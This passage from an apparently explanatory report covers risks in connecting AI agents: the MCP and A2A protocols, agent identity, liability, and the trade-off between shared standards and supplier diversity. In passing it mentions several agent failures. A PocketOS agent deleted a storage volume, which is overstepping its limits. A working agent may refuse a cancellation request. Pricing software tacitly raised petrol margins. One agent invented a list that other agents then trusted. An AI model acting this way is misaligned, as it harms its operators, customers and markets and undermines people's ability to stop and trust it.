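Other laws fill some of the gaps. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, for example, requires cloud and content-delivery companies to report significant incidents. But each company's report covers only that company's side of a junction. Reid and colleagues add that public databases of AI incidents mostly collect harms that are already public, so failures that companies catch internally rarely reach anyone who could learn from them.

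### What agent protocols settle

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool interface mentioned earlier, in November 2024. A program called an MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, with a written description of each. The server can label a tool as destructive, but the label is only a hint, and a dishonest operator could leave it out.

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and the ways another agent can log in. The other agent can then send it a task and follow the task's status, such as "working" or "completed". It can also ask to cancel the task, but the agent doing the work may refuse. That agent's owner, by contrast, can shut it down without asking.

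Both protocols reduce format mismatches but do much less to prevent differences in meaning. As Reid and colleagues note, two organisations can still attach different consequences to a field such as "deadline". A well-formed MCP request to delete a storage volume would have harmed PocketOS as much as the one its agent sent. Participants can agree on a shared vocabulary, and their agents can restate the terms of a deal before committing to it. This works best for terms that leave little room for interpretation, such as prices and dates.

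The problem of identifying agents is partly solved. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. On the open internet, technical standards for digital credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Websites once had a similar problem with security certificates, and a free service called Let's Encrypt largely solved it. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job. In the meantime, large vendors could adopt incompatible systems.

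Without reliable identities, one person can pose as many people. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. A rating system that counted each agent on such a network as an independent voice would be easy to manipulate. Even a verified identity shows only who owns an agent, not whether the agent is honest or competent.

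Protocols also don't change incentives. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after those sellers adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit way to communicate with each other, so a better message format would not have prevented the increase.

Liability depends on contracts and courts. In a 2024 case cited by Pan and colleagues, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The case involved one company and one customer. Liability would have been harder to decide if the customer's own agent had misread correct advice, or if each agent had understood the same word differently. Organisations that share a platform can agree in advance on whose records count and who bears the loss.

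### Shared standards or diversity

Shared standards and suppliers reduce mismatches but make correlated failures more likely. The case for sharing is strong when many systems need to communicate. If 20 systems each use their own format and every pair exchanges data, engineers have to maintain 190 translations. With a common format they need only 20, one for each system. One repair to a shared component can also protect everyone who uses it, and a large supplier can afford better engineers and security than most of its customers.

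Diversity matters because when a shared part fails, it fails for everyone who relies on it. Suppose two banks run on separate systems, each down 0.1% of the time. If both move to one supplier that is down only 0.05% of the time, each bank's downtime falls from 8.8 hours a year to 4.4. Before the move, a customer with an account at each bank lost access to both at once for only about half a minute a year, assuming the failures were independent. The move was sensible for each bank, but the customer now loses access to both for 4.4 hours a year, because neither account is a backup when the shared supplier is down.

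A bank that pays for a less common supplier protects other firms as well as itself. Because it gets only part of the benefit, it has little reason to do so, which is the best argument for regulators to get involved. Regulators can also see how many firms depend on each supplier.

Diversity also adds work and risk. Form3, one of the UK's designated companies, runs its payment services across several cloud providers at once. This design can survive the loss of one provider, but engineers have to keep data consistent across all of them and maintain the software that directs traffic. That software is a new junction, and if it fails, having several providers may not help.

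Systems that seem diverse can also share weaknesses. Rival chatbots went down together in November 2025 because they all relied on Cloudflare, and AI models from different companies make many of the same errors. Mixing models does not stop a false belief from spreading once agents trust each other's records. In AI Village, agents from several developers searched together for a list that one agent had invented.

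A reasonable compromise is to share formats and vary the systems behind them. Common formats make it easier to replace a supplier, so standards can increase diversity as well as reduce it, though a flaw in a standard still affects everyone who follows it. Diversity is most valuable where one system checks or replaces another, because a fault they share would defeat the check or the backup. A company that can afford only one alternative supplier should probably use it for its backup or checker.

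To make that choice well, companies and regulators need to know which suppliers are already shared. DORA gives supervisors part of this information by requiring financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments no platform sits between all the agents, so nobody can compile the same information about them.
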